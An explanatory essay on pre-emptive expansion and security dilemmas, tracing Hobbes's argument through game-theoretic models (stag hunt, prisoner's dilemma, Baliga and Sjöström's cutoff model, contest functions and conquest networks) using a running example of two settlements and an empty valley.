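# Taking resources early as insurance against an expanding rival

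## What does it mean to take resources for defence?

Pre-emptive expansion means taking resources now, mainly so that a possible rival cannot later take them or outgrow the taker. The resources may be land, water, energy or industrial capacity, and the taker may have little other use for them. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the best-known early argument for it in the seventeenth century. Political scientists and economists have since restated his argument using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The argument now also comes up in debates about advanced artificial intelligence and space settlement.

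Suppose two settlements lie on either side of an empty valley. The people of the western one have all the land they can farm and would gladly leave the valley alone, but they aren't sure the easterners would do the same. If the easterners also want only what they have, the valley stays empty and both sides save the trouble of clearing and guarding it. If the easterners want more, they may move in, and a generation later they could have twice the fields, twice the people and an outpost a few hours' walk from the western gate. The westerners could fight them then, but from a worse position. So they consider putting a fort and a few farms in the valley this year, only to keep the easterners from taking it. The easterners may be considering the same move for the same reason.

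### Hobbes's argument

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes asked how people would live without a government. His answer, in chapter 13, starts from the idea that people are roughly equal. Nobody is strong enough to be safe, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by a trick or by joining with others. People of roughly equal ability have roughly equal hopes, and when two of them want something they can't both have, they become enemies. Anyone who plants, builds or holds a good site can expect others to come in a group and take what they have. The new holder then faces the same danger from the next group.

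The result is what Hobbes calls diffidence, which then meant distrust. He writes that the most reasonable protection is "anticipation", which means mastering as many others as one can, by force or trickery, until no remaining power is large enough to be a danger. So far the argument does not assume that anyone enjoys conquest. Hobbes then adds that some people do, and pursue it "farther than their security requires". Others "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds", but they will not survive for long if they only defend themselves while the conquerors grow. They too must increase their power by invasion, and Hobbes concludes that this ought to be allowed.

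The passage describes two kinds of actor. A greedy type prefers taking more even if it is sure that others will not. A moderate type would leave things as they are if it were sure that others would too. Commentators often call Hobbes's lovers of conquest "dominators", though the word is not his.

Hobbes's argument that the greedy drive the moderate to expand too rests on two assumptions, and he does little to defend either. The first is that conquest leaves the conqueror stronger for the next attack. The second is that a defender who stays put cannot hold out against a larger enemy. If walls are cheap to build and sieges ruin the attacker, the westerners can safely let the easterners have the valley.

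Hobbes also puts a condition on the permission. In chapter 14 he gives the first law of nature, that people should seek peace as far as they have hope of obtaining it and use the means of war only when they cannot. They should give up their right to take everything when others do the same, but Hobbes thinks no one has a duty to give it up alone and "expose himself to prey". So whether a moderate person may take more depends on what they can expect of others.

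### Strikes, wars and expansion

People usually apply the word "pre-emptive" to attacks. Someone who strikes pre-emptively believes that an attack is imminent and wants the advantage of moving first. The usual example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, though some scholars class it as preventive. In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy defines preventive war as the use of military force to forestall an adverse shift in power. The rival may have no plan to attack, but it is growing, and a war now looks better than a war or a humiliating bargain later. On Levy's account, pre-emptive attackers feel forced into a war they do not want, while preventive attackers want one soon to avoid the risk of fighting later on worse terms.

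The argument for preventive action is very old. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström (2011) quote the Greek historian Thucydides on the Corinthian envoys who scolded the Spartans for waiting to deal with the Athenians until "their strength is greater".

Pre-emptive expansion stems from the same worry as preventive war, but it need not involve attacking anyone. Levy reserves the term preventive war for military force, and points out that states can also try to forestall decline by building up arms, finding allies or reviving their economies. Settling an empty valley would fit among those other methods. In expansion for gain, by contrast, the taker wants the resources themselves.

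| | What the actor expects | What it does | What would make it stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emptive strike | An imminent attack | Attacks first | Good evidence that no attack is coming |
| Preventive war | A rival that will be stronger later | Attacks while the odds are better | Good evidence that the rival will not grow, or will not exploit its strength |
| Expansion for gain | A profit | Takes the resource | A higher cost; the rival's restraint is not enough |
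| Pre-emptive expansion | A rival that may take the resource and grow | Takes the resource first | Good evidence that the rival will leave it alone |

The last column is harder to fill in for real cases. Baliga and Sjöström ask why the Swedish king Gustavus Adolphus entered the Thirty Years War. He may have done it for the honour of the Protestant religion, from fear that the Habsburgs would dominate the Baltic, or to gain the region's trade and customs revenue, and they suspect his motives were mixed. To someone on the eastern side of the valley, a fort built out of fear looks much like one built out of greed, and a greedy builder has good reason to claim fear. Rousseau, whom they also quote, thought many offensive wars were "unjust precautions" by which attackers meant to protect their own possessions.

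It also matters whether the resources already belong to someone. Hobbes was writing about invasion, in which people master others and take their goods, and he did not treat unclaimed land separately. Without government, he argued, there is "no mine and thine distinct", and a thing belongs to whoever can get it for as long as he can keep it. Outside that extreme, taking unclaimed land and taking a neighbour's land have very different consequences. Settlers in an empty valley limit their neighbours' room to grow, but they dispossess nobody and may not have to fight. If they seize the neighbours' fields instead, they immediately start the war they feared. A mistake is also worse in the second case. If the westerners have misjudged a peaceful neighbour, settling the valley will have wasted timber and goodwill, but seizing the fields will have meant attacking people who intended no harm.

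The line between defence and expansion can be hard to draw on a map. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes states that look for protective buffers in areas "empty of great powers", though people commonly live there. Expansion into these areas tends to lead to more expansion, because each new holding also needs protection. Jervis quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who complained that every five years or so he found a new sphere to guard to protect the gateways of India, and that the gateways were getting "further and further away from India".

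### Two payoff tables

The payoff table below shows what each settlement gets from every combination of staying out of the valley or occupying it. The numbers are invented, but they follow a simple model by Baliga and Sjöström in which the aggressive move can stand for entering a disputed territory. If both stay out, each gets 0. Occupying lowers a settlement's payoff by 4, for labour and guards, but a settlement that has the valley to itself gets 2 back. One that stays out while the other moves in loses 8, mostly in safety. Each cell lists the westerners' payoff first and the easterners' second.

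| | East stays out | East occupies |
|---|---|---|
| West stays out | 0, 0 | −8, −2 |
| West occupies | −2, −8 | −4, −4 |

A best response is the choice that gives one side the most, given what the other does. If the easterners stay out, the westerners' best response is to stay out too, because 0 is better than −2. If the easterners occupy, the westerners' best response is to occupy, because −4 is better than −8. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a combination of choices in which each side is making its best response, so neither can gain by changing its choice alone. This table has two equilibria, one in which both sides stay out and one in which both occupy, and everyone prefers the first.

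Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or an assurance game. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if each keeps to his post, but any of them might leave to chase a passing hare. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) assigns payoffs to these choices. A hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, a share in the deer is worth 4, and hunting deer alone brings nothing. A hunter who thinks his partner is equally likely to do either expects 2 from hunting deer and 3 from hunting hare, so he hunts hare. Similarly, at even odds the westerners expect to lose 4 if they stay out of the valley and 3 if they occupy it, so they occupy it even though they would most prefer it to be empty.

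Now suppose that occupying costs each side only 1, perhaps because both peoples like the land or enjoy ruling it. Nothing else changes.

| | East stays out | East occupies |
|---|---|---|
| West stays out | 0, 0 | −8, 1 |
| West occupies | 1, −8 | −1, −1 |

Occupying is now the better choice whatever the other side does, since 1 is better than 0 and −1 is better than −8. The only equilibrium is for both to occupy, which leaves each with −1 when both could have had 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the puzzle to work by Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and the name to Albert Tucker, who recast it with prison sentences. A prosecutor offers each of two prisoners freedom for testifying against the other. Each does better by testifying, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if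 they kept silent.

In the first table, the two moderate settlements take the valley only out of fear that the other will, so a believable assurance that each will stay out is enough to stop them. In the second table, both settlements are greedy and would take the valley even if they were certain that the other would stay out. An assurance is useless there, and somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance by punishing whoever moves in.

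Repeated dealings can also change the payoffs. Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma with a 60% chance of another round after each one, and compares a player who always defects with one who cooperates until the other defects. Against the conditional cooperator, cooperating earns 7.5 in total and defecting earns 7. Against the constant defector, defecting from the start earns 5 and trying to cooperate earns 4. Each player does best by matching the other, so the repeated game is a stag hunt and the difficulty is again trust. Repetition helps less when the resource is a valley, because a settlement that seizes it once may become too strong to punish.

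Officials have reasoned this way without using game theory. Jervis reprints part of a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built and Russia did not, Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and the money would still have been spent. W. G. Nicholson, who wrote the memorandum, favoured building. He never considered the case in which neither side built, and Jervis thinks the omission strongly biased the analysis. That case also distinguishes the two tables above, so without it we cannot tell whether Britain wanted the railway for its own sake or only feared a Russian one.

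### The security dilemma

A security dilemma is a situation in which what one actor does for its own safety makes others less safe. The term comes from John Herz's *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), written early in the nuclear stand-off between the United States and the Soviet Union. Herz applied it to any groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each group fears attack and gathers power to be safe, which leads the others to do the same, in a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation". Jervis treats this as a problem that the stag hunt leaves out, because a hunter who chases a hare lets the others down but does not give them something new to fear, as westerners do to the easterners when they fortify the valley. His example is the British navy between the world wars. Britain needed a fleet to protect its shipping, but any such fleet threatened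 every other country with a coast, trade or colonies, whatever the British intended. The dilemma is worse under some conditions, such as when attack is easier than defence. It does not account for every war, since the countries that feared Nazi Germany, for example, were not mistaking a frightened neighbour for an aggressive one.

### Which game Hobbes described

Philosophers have disagreed about which payoff table fits Hobbes's state of nature. John Rawls and David Gauthier read it as a prisoner's dilemma. Schaefer and Sohn (2021) object in *Unravelling into war* that this assumes everyone would rather attack a peaceful neighbour than live in peace with him, whereas Hobbes says that some people would be content within modest bounds. The prisoner's dilemma also gives fear no role, since each player attacks whatever he believes the other will do. Baliga and Sjöström instead find a stag hunt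 in Hobbes's rule that people should seek peace if others will, and otherwise defend themselves by all available means.

That is closer, but Schaefer and Sohn also criticize the stag hunt. It has no greedy types, though Hobbes clearly thought they existed. Peace is one of its equilibria, so it cannot show that war must follow. Its players fail to reach peace only because neither knows what the other will do, a problem that real neighbours could often solve by talking or by moving one at a time.

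Schaefer and Sohn also argue that Hobbes's case for war depends surprisingly little on greedy people, because competition and distrust arise among modest people too. The passage supports them, since Hobbes discusses "anticipation" before he mentions people who enjoy conquest. The westerners might therefore occupy the valley even if no neighbour is greedy, simply because they cannot rule out that one is.

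The westerners know their own payoffs but have to guess the easterners', so neither table matches their actual position. If the easterners are greedy, they will move in regardless, and the westerners' best response is to move in too and lose 4 rather than 8. If the easterners are moderate, both sides can stay out, provided that each trusts the other to do so. The westerners' best choice therefore depends on how likely they think each case is, which is the starting point for models in which neither side knows the other's type.

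## How likely must a greedy neighbour be before a moderate power takes more?

It makes sense for the westerners to settle the valley once they think it likely enough that the easterners will move in, even if they are not certain that the easterners are greedy. How likely it must be depends on what the westerners would give up to take the valley, what they would gain from having it alone, and what they would lose if the easterners had it alone. Baliga and Sjöström build a small game from these three quantities.

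A side that takes the resource loses c. If only one side takes it, that side also gains μ (mu), and the other loses d. If both hold back, both get 0. The two payoff tables for the valley were examples of this game. In both, μ was 2 and d was 8, while c was 4 for the moderate settlements and 1 for the greedy ones.

The cost covers everything that deters a people from taking, from timber and guards to a dislike of ruling others. Both sides know μ and d, and each knows its own cost but not the other's. Baliga and Sjöström assume that d is larger than μ, because conflict destroys value. A side is greedy if its cost is below μ, moderate if its cost is between μ and d, and firmly peaceful, or in their terms a "dominant strategy dove", if its cost is above d. A firmly peaceful side holds back even when it is sure that the other will take, because taking would hurt it more than losing the resource.

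Let p be the westerners' estimate of the chance that the easterners will take. If the westerners hold back, they can expect −pd. If they take, they pay c in any case and gain μ only if the easterners hold back, so they can expect (1 − p)μ − c. Taking is better when

p > (c − μ) / (d − μ)

Suppose μ is 1 and d is 4. Westerners with a cost of 2 should take more once p passes one third. If their cost is only 1.3, a p of 10% is enough, and if it is 3.7, they should hold back until p reaches 90%.

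That does not settle the matter, because p is the chance that the easterners will move in for any reason, not just greed. Moderate easterners may also move in, since they are making the same calculation about the westerners.

### Finding the cutoff

The value of p depends on how costs vary. In Baliga and Sjöström's simplest version, every cost between 0 and a maximum, c̄, is equally likely, and the two sides' costs are independent. If c̄ is 5, 20% of sides are greedy, 60% are moderate and 20% are firmly peaceful.

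A lower cost always makes taking more attractive, so each side's plan comes down to a cutoff, x. It takes if its cost is below x and otherwise holds back. If the easterners follow such a plan, the chance that they take is x/c̄. The westerners are indifferent when taking and holding back promise the same:

μ(1 − x/c̄) − c = −d(x/c̄)

Solving for c gives the cost at which they switch:

c = μ + (x/c̄)(d − μ)

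The two sides are in the same position, and in equilibrium they use the same cutoff. So c at the switching point must equal x:

x = μ + (x/c̄)(d − μ)

Multiplying by c̄ and collecting the terms in x gives

x = μc̄ / (c̄ − (d − μ))

With μ = 1, d = 4 and c̄ = 5, the cutoff is 5/(5 − 3) = 2.5. Half of all sides have a cost below 2.5, so they take. This half consists of the 20% of all sides that are greedy and another 30% that are moderate but take out of fear.

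Westerners with a cost of 2 belong to that 30%. If only greedy neighbours moved in, these Westerners would face a 20% risk, below their threshold of one third, and would leave the valley alone. The actual risk is 50%, so they move in. Both neighbours hold back in only a quarter of cases. If they could see each other's costs, they could both hold back whenever neither was greedy, which is 64% of the time.

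### How fear spreads, and what stops it

The jump from 20% to 50% is easier to follow in rounds. Greedy sides, whose costs are below 1, always take, so everyone faces at least a 20% chance that the neighbour will take. At that risk, anyone with a cost below 1.6 does better to take as well. Everyone can work this out, so the risk rises to 32% and the cutoff to 1.96. In the next round they rise to 39% and 2.18. Each increase is 60% as large as the one before, so the cutoff approaches 2.5, where the risk is 50%, without passing it.

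The rounds take no time, and nobody has to move into a valley for the fear to spread. They are stages in each side's reasoning about the other. Economists call the two sides' choices strategic complements, meaning that each is more inclined to take when it expects the other to. (If d were smaller than μ, the expectation would work the other way and fear could restrain taking.)

A similar chain of reasoning works down from the highest possible risk. Firmly peaceful sides, with costs above 4, never take, so the risk is at most 80%. At that risk, anyone with a cost above 3.4 holds back, which lowers the maximum risk to 68%. Then anyone with a cost above 3.04 holds back too. This chain also ends at 2.5, so that is the only equilibrium, whereas the stag hunt has two.

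The downward chain cannot start without firmly peaceful neighbours. If the highest possible cost falls from 5 to 4.2, only 5% of sides are firmly peaceful, the cutoff rises to 3.5, and 83% of sides take. If the highest cost is below 4, nobody is firmly peaceful and everyone takes. Baliga and Sjöström show that this holds however small μ is, and therefore however rare greedy sides are. The table gives the result for several combinations.

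| μ | d | c̄ | Greedy | Firmly peaceful | Take in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 1 | 4.5 | 5 | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| 1 | 4 | 4.2 | 24% | 5% | 83% |
| 1 | 4 | 3.9 | 26% | none | 100% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 2% | 20% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 4.2 | 2% | 5% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 3.9 | 3% | none | 100% |

In the last three rows, greedy neighbours are about equally rare, yet the share that takes ranges from 9% to 100%, so the number of greedy neighbours is a poor guide to how much taking there will be. It matters at least as much whether some neighbours would never take, and whether everyone knows that they exist.

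The bottom row also requires people to reason through many rounds. With those numbers, each round raises the cutoff by only 0.1, so the fear takes 39 rounds to reach everyone. Each side must follow the other's thoughts about its own thoughts to that depth, and be sure the other can too. Whether real people reason even a few rounds deep is a question for experiments.

The even spread of costs also matters, because it means that whenever one group decides to take, another group with slightly higher costs is nearly willing to. Suppose instead that 20% of sides are greedy and the rest have costs spread evenly between 1.6 and 5. The greedy sides create a 20% risk, which would lead anyone with a cost below 1.6 to take, but no side has a cost between 1 and 1.6. As a result, only 20% take instead of 50%. So before the westerners infer a general scramble from a few greedy neighbours, they should ask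 who the next most willing neighbours are and how close those are to taking.

### Does Hobbes's war need greedy people?

Hobbes makes a similar argument in a passage from *De Cive* quoted by Baliga and Sjöström (2024) in *Causes of War*. He grants that the wicked may be fewer than the righteous, but says that since we "cannot distinguish them" even honest people must suspect others and strike first. Philosophers who have put his argument into mathematical form disagree about how much it depends on the presence of wicked people.

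In books published in 1986, Gregory Kavka and Jean Hampton treated the state of nature as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so reputation can matter. Kavka argued that striking first is not always rational, because it marks the striker as a danger whom others should eliminate first. But we cannot tell from repetition alone whether to expect war. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody has a reason to cooperate in it, or then in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Schaefer and Sohn point out that if the rounds have no known end and the players are patient, peace and war are both equilibria, as are endless mixtures of the two.

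Hampton attributed war to short-sighted people who do not see that they would gain from cooperating over the long run. Schaefer and Sohn object that war would then break out only when fools are involved, whereas Hobbes thought that sensible people would strike first. Moehler (2009) objects in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* that even far-sighted people who believe that others are far-sighted will often fail to cooperate, because they have no assurance that the others will.

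Moehler considers this lack of assurance the main problem in the state of nature, so he models it as a stag hunt. In his example, cooperating yields 4 if the other person cooperates and −2 if not, while defecting yields 3 if the other person cooperates and 0 if not. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile only for someone who is at least two-thirds sure that the other person will cooperate. The payoffs do not determine whether people will be that sure.

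Eggers (2011), in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, tries to supply the missing step. He suggests that people who may be killed will choose the action whose worst result is least bad, and so will attack. In Baliga and Sjöström's game, everyone except the firmly peaceful would take under that rule. In the example that is 80% of sides, even if only one side in a million were greedy. Eggers plausibly argues that Hobbes's frightened people would think this way, but the rule is poor advice for the westerners, who would have to fortify the valley against any neighbour.

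Eggers is more persuasive on two other points. He argues that fitting Hobbes's text takes three payoff tables: a prisoner's dilemma for two greedy people, an assurance game for two moderate ones, and what Kavka called an assurance dilemma for a greedy person who meets a moderate one. He also traces the general fear to competition for goods that two people both need to survive and cannot share. Everyone has reason to worry even if such goods are scarce only in some places or at some times. The last well in a drought is a stronger source of fear than an empty valley that neither settlement needs.

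Two other models put greedy and moderate people in the same population. In one of them, Chung's *Hobbes's State of Nature* (2015), players are unsure which type they face and revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. War is the only equilibrium if there are enough greedy people, or if people value their own lives highly enough. The threshold for p shows how a high value on life can have the same effect as a large number of greedy people. Suppose every moderate side has a cost of 2 and μ is 1. If d is 4, moderate sides have to take if more than a third of their neighbours are greedy. If d is 11, one greedy neighbour in ten is enough, and if d is 101, one in a hundred.

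Schaefer and Sohn reject both routes as readings of Hobbes. Relying on a large number of greedy people gives them a bigger part than Hobbes did. Someone who set an unlimited value on his own life would refuse any kindness that carried the slightest risk, which is not how people behave. Hobbes also wrote that a life could be painful enough to make death seem a good. Still, Chung's point can affect the westerners even if they put a limited value on survival. If losing the valley could mean losing everything, a small chance of a greedy neighbour may be enough to make them take more.

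Vanderschraaf (2006), in *War or peace?*, thinks it unrealistic to assume that people in anarchy know enough about one another to work all this out. In his simulations they learn from repeated encounters, and some populations settle into peace and others into war, depending on how they start. A small percentage of greedy people can be enough to lead the rest into war, because the moderate people gradually copy them. Schaefer and Sohn object that his model would produce no war without greedy people, and that a simulation is not the kind of proof Hobbes wanted. The second objection matters to readers of Hobbes but hardly to the westerners, who would be content to know what usually happens. The important difference for them is that Vanderschraaf's moderates become aggressive only after meeting someone who is greedy or has learned to act that way, while Baliga and Sjöström's can become aggressive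 without ever meeting anyone.

### War without anyone who enjoys it

In Schaefer and Sohn's own model, two people get $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, he gets $3 and the other gets nothing. People also care about how much they have compared with others. Most dislike a gap in either direction, and a number α (alpha) measures how strongly, so that each dollar of difference takes away α dollars' worth of satisfaction. Someone with an α of 0.5 would prefer $2 each, because having $3 while the other has nothing is worth only $1.50 to him. Someone whose α is below one third would take the $3. He may be a true dominator, who has a negative α and enjoys being ahead, or he may just not mind the gap enough to give up the extra dollar.

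α also determines how sure a person must be that the other will cooperate before he does so himself. Someone with an α of one third must be certain, someone with an α of 0.5 must be 83% sure, and someone with an α of 1 must be 67% sure. In Schaefer and Sohn's example, every α between 0.2 and 1 is equally common. One person in six has an α below one third and always defects, so at most 83% can cooperate. That is too few for anyone with an α below 0.5, so those people defect too, which leaves only 62.5%. Even people with an α of 1 need 67%, so nobody cooperates.

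The same collapse happens no matter how few people have an α below one third, as long as the rest are spread evenly up to 1. If nobody has an α that low, everyone can cooperate, but everyone defecting is also an equilibrium.

Schaefer and Sohn conclude that war can happen without dominators. This is true if a dominator is defined as someone who enjoys being ahead. But people with an α between 0.2 and one third would take from a neighbour they knew was peaceful, and that is what the westerners mean by greedy. Schaefer and Sohn discuss this objection and accept that their model does not make war certain if there are no unconditional defectors.

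Their result also depends on the population not being too fair-minded. If α is spread evenly from 0.3 to 3, about 1% of people always defect, but the same formulas give an equilibrium in which 98% cooperate. Schaefer and Sohn allow for such cases, in which the unravelling stops partway. Universal defection is still possible in these cases, because in their model everyone defects against a person who is sure to defect.

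### Neighbours who resemble each other

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a side can't infer anything about its neighbour's cost of conquest from its own. Real neighbours often share a climate, a market and a history, so a people that would find conquest expensive has some reason to think its neighbour would too. If two moderate settlements have identical costs and both know it, they face a stag hunt again.

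Suppose the two costs are close but not identical. A side whose cost is right at the cutoff thinks its neighbour's cost is about as likely to be just below its own as just above, so it puts the chance that the neighbour takes at about one half. With μ = 1 and d = 4, taking at those odds is worthwhile only if the cost is below 2.5. Fear that starts with the greedy therefore spreads only to sides with costs below 2.5, even if nobody is firmly peaceful. Everyone taking is still an equilibrium in that case, but no longer the only one. The bleakest rows of the table thus depend on the assumption that neighbours' costs are unrelated.

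They also depend on the two sides playing the game only once. In the example where half of all sides take, an easterner who holds back reveals a cost above 2.5 and so cannot be greedy. If both sides held back and met again the next year with the same costs, they could safely hold back again. But a greedy people that expected this might hold back for the first year, then move in once the westerners had sent their guards home.

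In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) model a repeated game between two groups whose beliefs differ slightly. In each period, both groups choose between peace and attack. Both benefit from peace, and the game continues until either attacks. Suppose that peace gives each group 1 a year and that a benefit next year counts for 90% of the same benefit now. Permanent peace is then worth 10. Suppose also that a surprise attack on a peaceful neighbour is worth 8 to the attacker and 2 to the victim, and that each group gets 5 if they attack at the same moment.

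If both groups know exactly what peace is worth, they can keep the peace, because attacking a peaceful neighbour yields 8 and peace yields 10. The payoff to the victim of a surprise attack makes no difference, since nobody expects one in a peaceful equilibrium. Chassang and Padro i Miquel then assume that each group estimates the value of peace each year with a small error, so neither can be quite sure what the other will do. A group that attacks a peaceful neighbour loses 2, but a group that attacks when its neighbour is attacking gains 3, because it gets 5 instead of 2. At even odds the gain outweighs the loss, and peace breaks down. This happens even when the estimates are almost perfect. It can also happen after a long peace, because the value of peace changes from year to year and the groups have to estimate it again. In this example, peace would survive only if it yielded more than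 1.1 a year instead of 0.8.

Chassang and Padro i Miquel call the gain from attacking a peaceful neighbour the predatory motive, and the gain from attacking rather than waiting to be attacked the pre-emptive motive. In the first valley table, a settlement that occupies the valley alone ends up 2 worse off than if it had left the valley empty. If the other side occupies the valley, occupying it too leaves the settlement 4 better off than staying out. By their test, the peaceful outcome in this table would not survive small doubts.

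An arms build-up can make peace easier to keep when both sides have exact knowledge, but harder when they have small doubts. Suppose both groups acquire more weapons, so that a surprise attack is worth 7 to the attacker and nothing to the victim, and a simultaneous attack is worth 4.5 to each. With exact knowledge, peace now has to be worth only 0.7 a year to last. With small doubts, it has to be worth 1.15, because the weapons have made it worse to be caught unprepared. If the weapons are so destructive that both sides are ruined whoever strikes first, neither motive for attacking remains. Chassang and Padro i Miquel think this may explain why nuclear weapons helped to keep the peace in the Cold War while semi-automatic guns have fuelled civil wars in Africa.

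Outside intervention can also make war either more or less likely. If both groups know exactly what peace is worth, peacekeepers who are expected to arrive late make war more likely, because they cut short the fighting that would have punished the attacker. If the groups have small doubts about what peace is worth, these peacekeepers can make war less likely, because they also limit what the victim of a surprise attack could lose. They help most where the victim's position would keep getting worse without them.

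Surprisingly, peace can survive small doubts more easily when one group is far stronger than the other. It survives if the product of what each group would lose by attacking a peaceful neighbour is larger than the product of what each would save by attacking rather than waiting to be attacked. For the equal groups in the first example, these products are 2 × 2 = 4 and 3 × 3 = 9, so peace fails. Suppose instead that peace is worth 10 to each group, but the strong group gets 9 from a surprise attack, 8.5 from a simultaneous one and 8 if it is the victim, while the weak group gets 2, 1 and 0.5. The products are then 1 × 8 = 8 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so peace holds. The strong group risks little by waiting, and the weak group has little to gain from striking first. But if the strong group could get 11 from a surprise attack, it would attack even if it expected permanent peace. Peace therefore requires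 the weak group to keep enough weapons to make attacking it unprofitable.

A wide gap in strength can calm both sides, but that may not be a good reason for a moderate power to try to get well ahead of its neighbours. Chassang and Padro i Miquel take each group's strength as given and do not model how it got its weapons. While a power is still pulling ahead, its neighbours may have good reason to attack before the gap grows that wide.

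## When do extra resources make their owner safer?

The games so far took one number as given: how much a settlement loses if its rival has the valley to itself. For two moderate peoples, that loss is large mainly if the valley would help the rival win a later war. Economists describe the link with a contest function, a formula that turns two sides' resources into each side's chance of winning. In the most common version, a side with resources x beats a side with resources y with probability

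p(x, y) = x^γ / (x^γ + y^γ)

The exponent γ (gamma), called the decisiveness of resources, sets how much a lead in resources raises a side's chance of winning. Two sides with equal resources have even chances whatever γ is.

Suppose each settlement has resources of 1, and the valley would add another 1 for whoever farms it. If γ is 2, the westerners have a 20% chance of winning a war if the easterners farm the valley and an 80% chance if the westerners farm it. If the westerners hold the valley but can't use it, their chance is 50%, so half of the benefit comes from keeping the easterners out. If γ is 0.5, the three chances are 41%, 59% and 50%, so the valley is much weaker insurance.

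Extra resources also change who wants to fight. Suppose the westerners now have 2, the easterners have 1, and the winner of a war takes everything. If γ is 2, easterners who attack end up with 0.6 on average, less than they have now, so the westerners' lead protects them. If γ is 0.5, easterners who attack end up with 1.24 on average, so the westerners' lead gives the easterners a reason to attack. In general, the richer side gains on average from a fight when γ is above 1, the poorer side gains when γ is below 1, and neither gains when γ is exactly 1.

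### Attack now or wait

*The Strategy of Conquest* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch, 2021) uses this formula to study many rulers at once. Each ruler has a kingdom with some resources, and a network shows which kingdoms can reach each other. In every round, a randomly chosen ruler either stays at peace or attacks neighbours one after another, using all his resources each time. The winner of a fight takes the loser's kingdom, resources and borders, and the loser is out of the game. The game ends when all the remaining rulers choose peace or only one remains.

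Three rulers each have resources of 1. One of them can fight the other two in turn. He has a one-half chance of winning the first fight, and if he wins, he has 2 against the last ruler's 1. He can also wait while the other two fight, and then face the winner, who has 2 against his 1. The table shows his chance of ending up with everything.

| γ | Chance that a side with twice the resources wins | Fight both in turn | Wait, then fight the winner |
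|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

The case for expanding early therefore depends on whether a lead compounds. Dziubiński and colleagues prove that, for any three rulers, with equal resources or not, it is better to let the others fight first if γ is below 1, but better to join the first fight if γ is above 1, because the resources won there help so much in the second.

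Their main theorem is that if γ is above 1 and at least three rulers remain, every ruler attacks as soon as he gets a turn, and the wars continue until one hegemon owns everything. The result holds for any network in which a path joins every pair of kingdoms, and for any resources apart from exact ties. The proof starts from the richest ruler, who can always order his attacks so that he is stronger than each opponent when they fight. Every such fight raises his expected holdings, and waiting would only let his opponents merge. So at least one ruler always wants to keep fighting until only one is left, and the others know this.

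This is why even poor rulers attack rich ones. Imagine three kingdoms in a row with resources of 1, 2 and 4, and let γ be 2. If the poorest ruler has the first turn and attacks, he wins everything 7% of the time and ends up with 0.5 on average. If he waits, the other two may merge into a kingdom of 6 before he acts, and his average falls to 0.35. He would do better still if everyone stayed at peace, but the ruler with 4 won't agree to that.

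Dziubiński and colleagues also studied a version with one attack per turn, in which a ruler can't fight a whole series of wars while the others look on. They prove that a hegemon still emerges if only one ruler is strong, meaning that he can fight all the others in some order without ever facing a richer opponent. They have no proof for several strong rulers, but they calculated the outcome for thousands of random networks of ten kingdoms, and all ended in hegemony.

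More resources do not always improve a ruler's prospects, even when γ is above 1. Rulers then do best to attack their weakest opponent first, so a ruler who outgrows a neighbour may cause that neighbour to be attacked before him. Suppose γ is 2 and three rulers all border each other, two of them with resources of 3 and 2. If the third ruler has slightly less than 2, he becomes the hegemon about 30% of the time. If he grows to slightly more than 2, his chance drops to 26%, because the strongest ruler now attacks the ruler with 2 first, and the third ruler must face the winner. In a 2017 draft, Dziubiński and colleagues showed that only a ruler at the hub of a star-shaped network, whose neighbours can reach each other only through him, is always better off with more resources.

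### Rulers who only want to survive

All the rulers in this model want more, a motive the same draft describes as close to Hobbes's greed. Because none is moderate and none has to guess a neighbour's type, the model isolates the question of timing, and we can learn little from it about fear of a rare greedy neighbour.

Suppose instead that one of the three equal rulers in the example cares only about keeping his kingdom. If γ is 2, attacking both neighbours gives him a 40% chance of survival. If he holds back, he is safe unless the other two fight and the winner then attacks him, which would leave him a 20% chance. He should therefore attack only if he thinks that sequence is more than 75% likely. If γ is 4, the threshold is 56%, and it stays above 50% however large γ becomes. If γ is 1 or less, he should never attack first. Constant war in the theorem thus results from the rulers' desire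 to expand as well as from decisiveness.

Attacking two equals is a desperate way to become safe. Taking an empty valley is much less risky, so the threshold for doing it can be far lower.

### Peace when a lead counts for less

If γ is below 1, several kingdoms may stay at peace permanently because rulers who would gain from a single conquest expect it to lead to more wars. Suppose a central kingdom has 2.5 units of resources, three outer kingdoms have 1 each and can reach only the centre, and γ is 0.5. An outer ruler who attacked the centre and could then stop would expect to end up with 1.36 on average, more than the 1 he has. But if he won, he would hold 3.5, and the two remaining outer rulers would then want to fight him to the finish. Since he would have to win all three wars, he would expect only 0.94, so he leaves the centre alone.

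Dziubiński and colleagues prove that that kind of peace breaks down if one ruler is rich enough. The others then find his kingdom worth attacking, and the wars go on until one ruler has everything. In their calculations for random networks, peace was more common when kingdoms were more alike. A ruler who takes more may therefore destroy the peace that was protecting him. *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) reaches a related result with a different model, in which expanding one's territory now may raise the risk of conflict later.

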